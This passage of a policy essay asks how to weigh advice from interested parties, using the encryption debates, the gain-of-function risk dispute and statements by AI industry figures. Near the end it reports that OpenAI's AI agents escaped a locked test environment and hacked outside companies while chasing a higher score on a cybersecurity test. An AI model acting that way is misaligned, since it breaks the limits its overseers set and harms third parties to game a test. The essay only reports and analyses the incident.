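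Academics also had something to gain from the dispute. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had stopped trying to work out what was right and had listened to his ego, thinking he would never have more influence on society. Looking back, he would still have done most of what he did. His motive is a reason to check his argument about the key, but the argument is sound.

Officials also disagreed with one another. Walling, Parker and Wood wrote *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (1981) under a contract with NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. They questioned the assumption that civilian cryptography and national security must conflict, because weak civilian systems might themselves endanger the country. Hellman had made the same argument in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer. An agency responsible for commerce had more reason to commission such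 a study than one responsible for interception.

### The Clipper chip and a committee with security clearances

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a technical compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves. This arrangement is called key escrow. Officials presented it as a way to give the public good encryption without losing wiretaps, while critics saw it as putting the needs of the police and intelligence agencies above everyone else's security.

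Part of the critics' case soon proved correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could trick the chip into encrypting a call without giving investigators the information they needed to find the key. The chip checked that information with a code only 16 bits long, so a computer could try tens of thousands of values until it found a forgery that passed. The flaw meant that this design would not reliably catch a determined criminal, but it did not show that every escrow system would fail.

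Officials often answered their critics by saying that anyone who knew what they knew would agree with them. Inman argued in 1982 that the government could not publish its reasons, because they were often more sensitive than the research itself. This concern had some basis, since Libya changed its codes after American officials revealed in 1986 that they had read Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin. But outsiders could not tell whether the secret reasons were good ones.

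In November 1993 Congress asked for an independent study of cryptography policy and required the NSA and other defence agencies to cooperate. The National Research Council published the study in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The committee's 16 members included Hellman, a former US attorney general, executives from computer and telephone companies, and Ann Caracristi, a retired deputy director of the NSA. Its chair, Kenneth Dam, had been deputy secretary of state and a vice president of IBM, according to the council. Thirteen members held full security clearances and received classified briefings.

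Those 13 agreed that the secrets mattered for particular decisions, such as how to treat a given country, but were not essential to the broad choice of policy. The whole committee then recommended that no law should ban any form of encryption within the United States, that Congress should debate the subject in public, and that the government should gradually relax its export controls without abolishing them. The National Research Council judged that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996) called this a sharp turn away from the administration's policy.

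If secret knowledge had been the main reason for the officials' position, the briefings should have moved the cleared members towards it. They evidently did not move them far enough to support it, and one of those who signed the final report had helped to run the NSA. This is better evidence than any survey of experts in the dispute could give, because the outsiders actually saw the material. It is still not a clean experiment, for several reasons:

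- The committee could not be certain that agencies had shown it everything. It relied on the fact that the agencies had every incentive to make their best case, and on members with long experience of classified work, who heard nothing in the briefings that contradicted what they knew.
- The members met for 23 days and had to agree on a text, so the report may hide differences between them. A better test would have recorded each member's opinion privately before and after the briefings.
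- The National Research Council chose the members partly for balance, and no one can say whether a different 16 people would have reached the same conclusion.

The briefings also tested a policy preference more than a forecast. The committee accepted that the spread of encryption would probably weaken traditional interception of foreign messages. But Congress had asked it to consider commerce and privacy as well as national security and law enforcement, while NSA officials were responsible mainly for interception and protecting government secrets. The committee could therefore believe the officials' forecasts and still reject their advice, which fits the explanation based on job duties.

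The 1980 study group gave the NSA the benefit of the doubt even though its members had no clearances, while the 1996 committee, whose members had them, told the government to change its policy. Access to secrets may have made the later group more confident in disagreeing. But businesses also needed encryption far more by 1996, so we can't separate the effect of access from that of 15 years of new technology.

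The committee's way of working may have mattered too. ACM (1994), a report by a panel of the main American computing society, had given the law-enforcement, national-security and privacy views a chapter each. That format presents each position at full strength but does not require anyone to answer the others. Members of the National Research Council committee had to explain to one another why a cipher that protects a criminal's messages also prevents crime by protecting trade secrets. Dam wrote that at first the members wondered whether they could talk to one another at all.

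The government abandoned Clipper and in 2000 removed most of its controls on exporting commercial encryption, moving in the direction the committee had recommended. This shows that the committee was right that the spread of encryption was hard to stop, but not how much intelligence the country lost as a result.

### Officials who changed position after leaving office

Several senior officials have defended strong encryption after leaving jobs in which they or their agencies had sought to limit it. In 2014, Corrigan-Gibbs asked one of them, Inman, whether he would make the same decisions again. Inman said he would have been less concerned with protecting the NSA's ability to collect intelligence and more interested in how quickly good ciphers could reach companies. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm poor commercial security can do.

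Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA when the administration proposed Clipper, supported it. But in July 2015 he wrote in the *Washington Post* with Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, and William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defence. They argued that the country was better off with encryption everywhere, without built-in access for the government, and that investigators would find other ways to do their work. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, said in early 2016 that he disagreed with James Comey, then director of the FBI, and that end-to-end encryption was good for America. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it or hand it to the police.

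James Baker's case is the most informative. As the FBI's general counsel, he helped lead its 2016 legal fight with Apple over a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. In October 2019, less than two years after leaving the bureau, he wrote on the legal website *Lawfare* that public-safety officials should embrace encryption. He still thought encryption hampered investigations, but he had concluded that Congress would not act and that foreign governments' attacks on American networks were the greater danger.

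The obvious reading is that the job had shaped the view, and that the view changed when the job did. If so, advice from serving officials deserves some correction for their role. Other explanations also fit:

- **New employers.** Chertoff had founded a security consultancy, where Hayden also worked, and technology companies benefit from strong encryption. But McConnell had spent years at Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor whose main customer is the federal government, so a commercial motive would not clearly have pushed him towards Apple's side.
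- **New evidence.** The F-35 theft and later intrusions showed how much harm weak security could cause.
- **Changed technology.** Clipper was designed for telephones. By 2015 people kept their bank accounts, medical records and photographs on the devices that they carried, so encryption protected far more.

Comparing these former officials with people who stayed in government helps to separate the explanations. In 2015 Comey could see at least as much evidence about hacking as McConnell could, and the technology was the same for both, but Comey kept asking for access to encrypted data. So did Christopher Wray, who led the FBI when Baker changed his mind. Both groups had the new evidence and technology, so these cannot explain the difference on their own.

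That comparison suggests that officials' roles influenced what they said, but it can't show whether the roles also influenced what they believed. The director of the FBI speaks for an organisation that needs evidence for trials. Comey might have privately agreed with McConnell and still considered it his duty to argue the bureau's case. McConnell and Hayden had also come from the NSA, which has more ways than an ordinary police force to obtain a message without the key. They may have differed from Comey even while all three were in office, because their agencies had different capabilities.

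Baker and Comey came from the same agency, which avoids that problem, but two people are a very small sample. There is probably also a selection effect, because a newspaper has more reason to publish a former spy chief who breaks with the intelligence agencies than one who repeats their position. Nobody appears to have counted how many former officials kept their old views.

At least one official does not fit the simple account. William Barr spent years as chief lawyer at the telephone company Verizon between two terms as US attorney general. Back in office in 2019, he demanded that technology companies give investigators a way into encrypted products, so his time in the private sector had evidently not made him an opponent of access. But American telephone companies already had to make their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps, so a similar rule for Apple would have put little burden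 on his old employer.

A former official's change of position is most useful to someone taking advice when the official says what caused it. Inman pointed to stolen designs, and Baker to the deadlock in Congress and the threat from foreign hackers. A minister can check these reasons without deciding whether either man was sincere. It would also help to ask the official's successor whether the reasons are wrong or just carry less weight in the job.

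### Agencies on both sides since 2024

Two US agencies gave different advice about encryption in December 2024. Hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone companies and, according to press reports, reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, told senior officials and others likely to be targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI also recommended encryption, but it wanted "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning a system that companies can unlock when a court orders them to.

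The two agencies had investigated the same attack together, so secret knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. CISA's job is to keep intruders out, while the FBI's includes getting evidence from suspects' phones. The attack also gave new support to an argument from the Clipper years that access built for investigators will attract other people, though it does not prove that companies could never build a safer form of access.

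A similar conflict arose in Britain in January 2025, when the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional form of end-to-end encryption for files stored online. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February instead of weakening it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, had been recommending the feature to lawyers and others at high risk. The advice disappeared from the centre's website within weeks, possibly only because new users could no longer turn the feature on.

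In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which would have affected Americans' data. By October, newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. The European Commission planned a technology roadmap for 2026 on how investigators could lawfully read encrypted data without weakening security for everyone else. Cryptographers have argued since the 1990s about whether that is possible.

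Like the surveys of scientists, these cases suggest that an agency's purpose predicts its employees' views better than the fact that they work for the government. A minister who wants official advice on encryption should therefore consult at least two agencies, one that has to prevent the theft of data and one that has to read suspects' messages, and ask each about the drawbacks of the other's proposal.

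## Testing the pattern against the dispute over gain-of-function research

In the encryption disputes, declassified documents and working machines eventually showed who had been right about DES. The dispute over gain-of-function research is harder to settle because it concerns an accident or attack that both sides hope will never happen. In this debate, the term means research that may make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Supporters say this research helps health officials recognise dangerous viruses before they spread. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could misuse the published results.

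Many leading figures on both sides worked at universities, so type of employer explains less here than it did in cryptography. Their field, funding and personal involvement in the experiments may explain more, and the panels that advised on the research provide some evidence about each.

### Two panels and a reversal

The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects after convening a panel in 2006 to choose priorities for flu research. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed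 in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012) quotes a member of that 2006 panel, the virologist Robert Webster, who recalled that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

The US government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its 22 voting members had backgrounds in biology, medicine, national security and law. Sixteen listed a university affiliation, and the other six worked for foundations, companies or research contractors. In November 2011 they unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had disliked the idea of withholding information, but he concluded from the evidence that the work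 was too easy to repeat.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held its own meeting in Geneva in February 2012, also with 22 participants. CIDRAP News' *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012) noted that they included Fouchier and Kawaoka. Seven others ran or represented flu laboratories that work with the WHO, and another headed Fouchier's institute. The rest included health officials, an editor from each of the two journals and one specialist in ethics and health law, and no participant came from a defence or intelligence agency.

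The Geneva group agreed that publishing the complete papers after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing parts of them, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that two participants, Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication. Keim was the NSABB's acting chair. Fauci headed the NIH institute that had funded the studies and was a non-voting member of the NSABB.

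NIH then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March and largely reversed its advice.

| Panel | Members | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB, November 2011 | 22 voting members from biology, medicine, security and law | Withhold details of both papers (unanimous) |
| WHO meeting, February 2012 | 22 participants, mostly flu researchers and health officials | Publish both in full after a delay (Keim and Fauci did not support this) |
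| NSABB, March 2012 | 18 voting members of the same board | Publish Kawaoka's paper (unanimous) and a clarified version of Fouchier's (12 to 6) |

NIH (2012) announced that the government accepted the board's new advice.

The difference between the November and February results may reflect both who was in the room and what data they had seen. Peter Sandman, a risk consultant, told CIDRAP News that the many scientists at the WHO meeting would tend to oppose restrictions on research, and that the WHO also wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share virus samples. The Geneva participants had also seen unpublished data that the board had not. Fouchier and Kawaoka had explained, for example, that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone before.

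The board's March meeting partly separates these explanations, because the members had the same employers and training as before but had received the new information. Support for publishing Fouchier's paper rose from none of the members to two-thirds of those voting. So information probably mattered, as it did with the S-boxes, but it didn't persuade everyone. Keim had heard the Geneva presentations and still did not support full publication there.

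The options had also changed. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up restricted access quickly, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member who liked restricted access best, full publication second and no publication least would have switched votes without changing their view of the danger. Several members, including Keim, said afterwards that they would still have preferred restricted access.

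The members who split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper had heard the same briefings but disagreed about what the data meant. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not soon help anyone cause harm. The minority thought the viruses could spread this way and appeared as dangerous as the original virus. The majority also expected the results to help officials watch for threatening strains, but the minority doubted that surveillance was good enough to use them and feared that attention to these mutations would distract from more important ones in nature.

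The report doesn't list individual votes, but some members made theirs public. The microbiologist David Relman, the public-health researcher Michael Osterholm and the retired judge Susan Ehrlich were in the minority that voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. The virologist Michael Imperiale favoured publishing both papers. Four votes are too few to show whether virologists as a group were more willing to publish.

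### Osterholm's complaint

Two weeks after the March meeting, Osterholm wrote to NIH that it had planned the agenda and chosen the speakers in a way "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the leaked letter. Osterholm thought officials wanted to escape an awkward position, having paid for research that they then tried to keep partly secret. He did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive.

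He objected mainly that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research, so the board's decision would affect them. He also said the board had heard from nobody who tracked H5N1 in the field, although the case for publication relied on helping them. He called the classified security briefing "useless", partly because it ignored the risk that careless researchers might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

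CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge point by point. She said Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented on it. She also said that a US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance, and that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality. She added that other members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

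According to *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* (Maher, 2012), Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested scientists whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. Their emails could settle that dispute, but they could not show whether the agenda changed any votes. Osterholm was on the losing side, and he had presented some of the missing arguments at the meeting. His complaint is still useful because anyone can check it against a list of speakers. Rules for choosing a balanced panel therefore need to cover the people who brief it as well as its members.

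Funding was another possible source of bias. NIH had paid for the flu research, managed the board and funded many of its members. Imperiale admitted the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci said it was "preposterous" to think his institute would punish members for their votes. Fear of NIH cannot easily explain the board's first vote, when every member advised restricting two papers that NIH had funded. That fear could have had more influence in March, when NIH's director was telling the board that restricted access would not work.

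### The Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science

In July 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories, two groups of scientists published opposing statements and invited others to sign them. The Cambridge Working Group, which the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch helped to found, emphasized the risk of accidents. ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen* quotes the group's warning that creating new, highly transmissible strains of dangerous viruses "poses substantially increased risks". The group wanted scientists to curtail such experiments until someone had weighed the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ways of learning the same things.

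Scientists for Science was most concerned about losing knowledge. The group said in its statement that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and needed to do so to understand, prevent and treat disease. It argued that the benefits are hard to weigh in advance because they are often unexpected and build up over time. It therefore thought the best protection was to run laboratories well rather than to limit the kinds of experiment. The two groups agreed that accidents were a serious matter and that scientists should discuss the risks, but disagreed about which side had to prove its case before an experiment went ahead.

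The two lists can't establish that epidemiologists opposed virologists, though the well-known names on them can suggest it. Counting the signatories by field would show how common each field was in each camp, but not how likely a member of that field was to join it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60 of 100 signatories on one side are virologists. If the field has 6,000 members, 99% of them did not sign. They may have disagreed with the statement, never seen it or disliked petitions. Finding out whether the two fields' views differ would require surveying a random sample of each.

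### How two estimates came to differ by a factor of 40 million

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk. Thomas Inglesby directed a centre for health security. They multiplied two quantities:

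chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

For the first, they used US records of laboratories that handle the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010 there were four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four safety levels, in 2,044 laboratory-years. A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year, so the rate was about 0.2%. For the second, they took a range of 5% to 60% from models of how flu spreads. The results per laboratory-year are:

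- 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%
- 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%

They also made another estimate using data from Fauci's institute. Staff in its biosafety level 3 laboratories had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. That rate implied a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They put the toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but those inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. The lower published figure looks like a mistake, since their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million (0.01% × 17 million = 1,700).

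Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same American records but estimated the risk for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that someone there would catch an infection and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years. Per laboratory-year, his range is roughly 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks that gap into the steps that produced it.

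| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, and treats none as fewer than one | 4 | Accident records |
| Counts people instead of laboratories | 3.4 | Ten people in his laboratory, against an average of 34 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccinates staff | 2.9 | Studies of flu vaccines in healthy adults |
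| Gives antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients and contacts |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumed, citing studies of vaccines and drugs |
| Quarantines exposed staff | 100 | Assumed, from the usual number of contacts |
| The altered virus spreads less well | 2 | Ferret experiments, with the size assumed |

The first five steps make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread 20,000 times less likely. Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, multiply to 100,000. Without them, the gap would shrink from a factor of about 40 million to a factor of about 400.

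Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each safety measure worked, and he described his numbers as conservative. He also reasonably objected to using an average, because his staff had high antibody levels and worked with airtight cabinets that ordinary level 3 laboratories lack. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed better containment, vaccination and drugs among the reasons their estimate might be too high.

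Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, accepted that a risk assessment should allow for such measures, but called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also disputed how Fouchier had treated the absence of recorded viral infections. If the yearly chance of an infection is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* laboratory-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians commonly use 3/*n* as the upper limit on *p* after observing no events. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for infections of all kinds.

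Even that limit is too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include work on bacteria and at other safety levels. Fouchier acknowledged the problem with safety levels. If a quarter of those years had been level 3 work on viruses (an invented share), the limit would be about 0.6%. The correct share would have helped both sides, but the government had not published it. Accidents elsewhere show that viruses can infect laboratory staff. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites laboratory-linked outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

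A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied his safety measures as though they worked independently. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. If the chance is 10%, and quarantine cuts transmission a hundredfold when staff know about the exposure, then on average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 of the original risk remains. Quarantine therefore reduces the risk only about ninefold.

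Some accidents would bypass the measures. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that came to light in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also found double counting. Many of the workers in the American records had already been vaccinated or treated after exposures, so the 0.2% rate partly included those benefits. They thought drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred.

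The two sides also disagreed about what ferret experiments show about people. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and that the research was valuable for surveillance only if ferret results did predict what happens in people. Fouchier answered that animal experiments can reveal how viruses spread in general, even if each result needs checking before anyone applies it to humans.

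The same test applies to the critics, who doubted that the results could predict natural pandemics but included in their risk estimate the possibility that the viruses would cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby conceded that this uncertainty should lower their estimate somewhat. Their position is still coherent, because a modest chance of catastrophe can be a good reason for caution, while a surveillance team needs predictions that are usually right.

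### What the authors' positions explain

Fouchier declared that the European Union and NIH funded his work on these experiments, and that he was an inventor on a flu-related patent. He stood to lose a research programme if the pause became permanent. But he also knew more than any outsider about his laboratory's equipment and staff, especially the cabinets, the antibody levels and the quarantine policy. This knowledge helped him much less in estimating how far those measures reduced the risk, and most of the gap came from those estimates.

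All eight of his changes lowered the estimate. Motivational bias could produce that pattern, but so could an honest attempt to list safety measures, since they are meant to lower risk. Someone with less at stake might also have listed ways each measure could fail.

Lipsitch and Inglesby did not run such experiments and so had less to lose, but they were not neutral. Lipsitch had already taken a public position through the Cambridge Working Group. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good* reports that in January 2015 he called the research "exceptionally risky" and wanted it stopped altogether. Training may also have influenced the method, since an epidemiologist is used to starting from how often something happens in a population, while a virologist who has designed a laboratory naturally starts from its safeguards.

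These facts help a decision-maker choose which inputs to check. Someone who accepted Fouchier's tenfold allowance for equipment and training, but none of his other changes, would estimate a 0.001% to 0.012% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. That is a tenth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and four million times Fouchier's.

Even if both sides agreed on the probability of a laboratory pandemic, they would still disagree about the benefits. Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics had occurred about once every 30 years, or roughly 3.3% a year. If a laboratory pandemic would be as deadly as a natural one, a laboratory with a 0.1% yearly risk of causing one would have to prevent about 3% of natural pandemics to break even. Fouchier's own estimate of the risk was so low that almost any benefit would be enough. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a harder test, which would count only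 the benefits beyond what the same money could bring through other flu research or better vaccines.

### The 2016 assessment

The US government tried to get an answer from someone outside both camps. NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess risks and benefits, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016). NSABB advised on the design. Casagrande led the risk and benefit assessment. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study with three parts: a numerical estimate of the risk of accidents, a partly numerical assessment of theft and misuse, and an assessment of benefits.

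Gryphon compared altered pathogens with the natural strains that laboratories already studied. This avoided some of the argument about absolute probabilities, because many uncertain factors, such as how often workers make mistakes, affect both sides of the comparison. But it left part of the policy question open. If an experiment makes an accident five times as dangerous, a government still needs to know whether the original danger was one in a million or one in a thousand.

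The assessment did estimate one absolute risk, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*: a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year that such research in the United States would accidentally cause a pandemic. If four American laboratories did the work, the average for each would be 0.0005% to 0.025% a year. That range overlaps with the lower part of Lipsitch and Inglesby's and is more than 100,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. The comparison is rough, since Gryphon also studied coronaviruses and Fouchier was describing one unusually secure laboratory.

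The same paper shows how much further assumptions can change the total. It doubled Gryphon's figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research took place in the United States. This gave a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

Hiring an outside firm removed one conflict of interest but left another, because NIH funded much of the research under review, paid for the assessment and oversaw the contractor. Lynn Klotz, a scientist at an arms-control organisation, objected in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (Klotz, 2015) that critics had less than a month to examine a report of about a thousand pages. Klotz therefore reviewed only the chapter on accidents. Such a short deadline favours people who already know the material, many of whom do the research themselves.

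Klotz had also challenged Fouchier's calculation. Fouchier (2015) answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* that Klotz had not justified any other way of adjusting for safety measures, which Fouchier called the key challenge in the debate. The two sides held similar views on the need for better data. After finishing the assessment, two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. For example, experiments on how often trained staff fail to notice an exposure would test one of the most important assumptions.

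### US policy after the assessment

In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own rules that December, and NIH lifted the funding pause. The rules required funding agencies to refer certain proposals to a group of reviewers from several fields before paying for them. The department kept the reviewers' names confidential, so outsiders could not check how many were virologists, safety specialists or security experts.

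In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that covered more pathogens and combined two sets of rules. The scientist proposing an experiment would first judge whether it needed review, and the scientist's institution and the funding agency then had to check that judgment. The scientist usually understands the experiment best, but also gains most if nobody else looks at it. Keim had objected in 2012 that an earlier policy did not require review by disinterested people, and the 2024 policy met this objection only in part.

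The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, and ended funding for such research in countries including China and Iran.

Both the 2024 policy and the order depend on someone deciding which experiments they cover. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned in 2014 that the term "gain of function" was too broad because it also describes techniques unrelated to pandemics. A virologist asked to apply the term may think of routine work that a ban would stop, while a security official may think of the few experiments that could start an outbreak. An official who wants advice from both could give them the same ten proposals and ask which ones the rule should cover and why.

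## Judging public statements by people with a stake in AI

Fouchier and his critics published their calculations, so readers could check each step. Public statements about AI rarely include enough detail for that. A chief executive posts an essay, a presidential adviser replies on social media, a researcher resigns, and a minister may have a day to decide how much any of it should change the government's view.

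### Five questions for a single statement

The minister should start by picking out one claim. An essay may contain an estimate, a frame and a policy preference, and the writer's interests can affect each differently. These questions then help to weigh the claim:

1. What can the speaker observe? Having used an unreleased model gives nobody special insight into how China will react to a new law.
2. What do the speaker and their employer gain if people believe the claim? The gain may be sales, but it may also be funding, recruits or a reputation for foresight.
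3. What is the speaker free to disclose? Contracts, secrecy laws and fear of dismissal all keep evidence out of public statements, so silence is not agreement.
4. Does the statement cost the speaker anything, after counting any harm it does to their rivals?
5. Do people with opposite interests agree with the claim, or with part of it?

Outsiders may be able to check some parts of an announcement but not others. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Only Anthropic could observe what its models had done, but outside experts could judge whether the attack mattered in practice. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they noted that it needs an impractical amount of computing power.

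### When cost is evidence

A statement against interest is one that leaves the speaker worse off. It is stronger evidence than a convenient statement because the speaker had less reason to make it if it were false.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. (All the numbers here are invented.) If a warning would simply lose customers, the developer might issue one in 60% of cases where the model is dangerous and 10% of cases where it is not. The warning is then six times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the minister's odds of danger rise from 3:7 to 18:7, a probability of 72%.

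Now suppose the warning would also help bring in rules that hurt the developer's rivals. The developer might then issue it in 50% of cases where the model is harmless. The warning would be only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so the minister's estimate should rise only to 34%.

A rule that applies equally to every company can still hurt a large company's smaller rivals more. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half. The large company may gain more from the start-up's difficulties than it spends on the audit, so it can profit from asking for regulation even when the request looks costly.

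Critics of regulation can also appear to speak against their own interests. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. Such an oligopoly would raise the value of his Anthropic shares. But Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir and runs a venture capital firm, and other companies he backs might do better under lighter rules. Without knowing the size of each holding, outsiders can't tell whether he would gain or lose overall from the rules.

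### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in a post dated 2 August.

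The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could observe a lot and had a recent reason for concern. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

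But they had little to lose by signing. The letter did not commit anyone to stop anything, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too. OpenAI endorsed it in a company statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a slower race but any one that slows down alone falls behind. That explains why sincere employees would ask a government for help instead of stopping work. A company that only wanted to look responsible would also have endorsed the letter. So the letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence of how large they think the risk is or what colleagues who did not sign believe.

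The signatories of another letter went against their employers' commercial interests by asking them to pass up government business and side with a competitor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the Pentagon's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

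### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

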